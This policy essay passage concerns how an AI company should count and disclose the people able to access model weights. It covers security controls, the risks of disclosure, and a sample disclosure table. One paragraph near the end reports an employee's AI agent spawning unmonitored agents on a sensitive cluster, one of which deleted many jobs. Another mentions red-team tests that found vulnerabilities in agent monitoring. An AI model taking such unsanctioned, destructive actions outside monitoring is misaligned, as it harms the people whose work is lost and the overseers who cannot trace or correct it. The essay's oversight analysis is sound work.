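Some good security measures don't change the number of people counted as having access. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists several. Employees with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, only approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. All three make a stolen login less useful, but the employee who owns the login has the same access as before.

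Suppose each of the 630 employees left in the invented company's count has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attacker stealing their login and using it to get the weights. If these chances are independent, the company's yearly risk is about 6 percent. Halving each employee's chance would reduce the risk to about 3 percent, and so would removing access from 315 of them, but only removing access would change the published number.

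Better detection also doesn't change the number unless the definition has a detection limit. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that such traps work. If this one did, it might catch a thief early, but it wouldn't remove anyone from the count.

A safety measure can even raise the count. At its third level, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger, which for this company means 150 people. If 30 new security engineers need root access to investigate break-ins, the count rises from 1,530 to 1,560, though the company is probably safer with them. A published count should therefore come with a short explanation of why it changed.

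### Whether publishing the detail helps attackers

A company might object that a table like the one above would help spies, because it shows which routes are open to the most people and which have no second approver. A foreign intelligence service that reads "400 people can change deployment code without approval" knows what kind of engineer to recruit.

The objection has some official support. The US government blacked out the numbers of privileged users in the public version of the NSA report, so it evidently thought they were worth hiding. According to rud.is, Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report, partly to keep the details out of search engines and AI training data.

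But the objection is much stronger for some details than for others. An attacker could use an unfixed weakness, an administrator's name, or a list of exceptions to the output limit to choose a target. The total of 630 employees is of very little use to an attacker, since anyone planning to recruit an engineer can already find hundreds of them on professional networking sites. For years, the US government published the number of people with security clearances.

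Anthropic's practice suggests that a company can disclose some security details and withhold others. Anthropic published its list of ten controls, including the hourly logins, but redacted a nearby appendix entirely for public safety. A headcount is less useful to a thief than some of the controls on that list.

If a company reveals that exactly three people can rewrite the key's rules, an attacker who knows the organization may be able to identify them. The company could instead report any group under 50 as "fewer than 50" and give the exact figure only to a reviewer. It could also close a weak route before describing it.

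Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar division for audits in general. They argue that public transparency isn't enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Independent auditors would see the confidential material, the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Especially sensitive information could go to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

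The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors have also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan. A board could ask for the full count then, whatever the company decides to publish.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep parts of the count confidential, but not to withhold the total.

### A model disclosure

The invented company could publish the following after introducing both controls. It includes one group that isn't in the running table. Thirty-five employees have only one of the two storage permissions, but an employee who can read the files could still team up with someone who can decrypt them. Suppose 21 of the 35 have no other route to the weights. Adding the three people whom the two-person rule stopped from acting alone gives 24 people who would need an accomplice.

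| Line | Published statement | Evidence for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | One model, including late checkpoints and research copies, on October 1. Access means being able to get at least a quarter of the weights, at four bits each, within 30 days. | The register of copies, and the reviewer's own search for unlisted ones |
| 2. Employees with standing access who can act alone | 530, of whom 180 have root | Raw permission records, and a list of names with repeats removed |
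| 3. Employees who can act alone after requesting access | 100 more, of whom 45 used it last quarter | Request logs, the list of emergency accounts, and the names of people who can edit the eligible list |
| 4. Employees who need an accomplice | Fewer than 50 more | The exact figure (24), and a test of whether one person can give both approvals |
| 5. Researchers held back only by the output limit | 300 more, with a combined limit of 14 GB a year | A test transfer that should fail, and every exception to the limit |
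| 6. Outside staff | 900. Suppliers have not said how many could act alone. | Signed counts from suppliers under the same definition, or their written refusals |
| 7. Change since the last count | About 300 fewer people, nearly all because of the output limit and none because of a new definition | Saved records from both dates, and a recount of the old records under the current definition |

Lines 2, 3 and 6 add up to the broad count of 1,530. Lines 4 and 5 list people outside that total, so readers can add them back if they don't trust the two controls.

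The reviewer should recalculate the figures from the raw records instead of checking the company's arithmetic. For line 7, the company has to save a full copy of its permission records on the day of each count. The NSA couldn't have supported that line, because it had lost the first set of figures.

Records alone won't reveal every route. At its third security level, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team to attack the system and giving it employee credentials to test what an insider could do. The team could log in as one of the 300 limited researchers and try to get a large dummy file out. If the team succeeded, the company would have to move all 300 to line 2 until it fixed the problem.

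Similar tests have found problems elsewhere. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Inspectors at the NSA tried server rack doors and found some unlocked at three of the four sites they visited.

The reviewer should also ask what the logs leave out, especially for the 45 people in line 3. In another incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee's AI agent started other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee's use of AI or the other agents. Anthropic learned of those agents only because of the deletion, and it has no record that could confirm what the agent was trying to do. If someone at the invented company used temporary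 root through a similarly unmonitored agent, the count of 45 would be too low.

Finally, the company should say when the disclosure stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds, since a correct finding can become misleading within days. This company's count should expire if the company adds a cloud provider, raises the output limit or lets another team run code on the weights, even if the next yearly count is months away.
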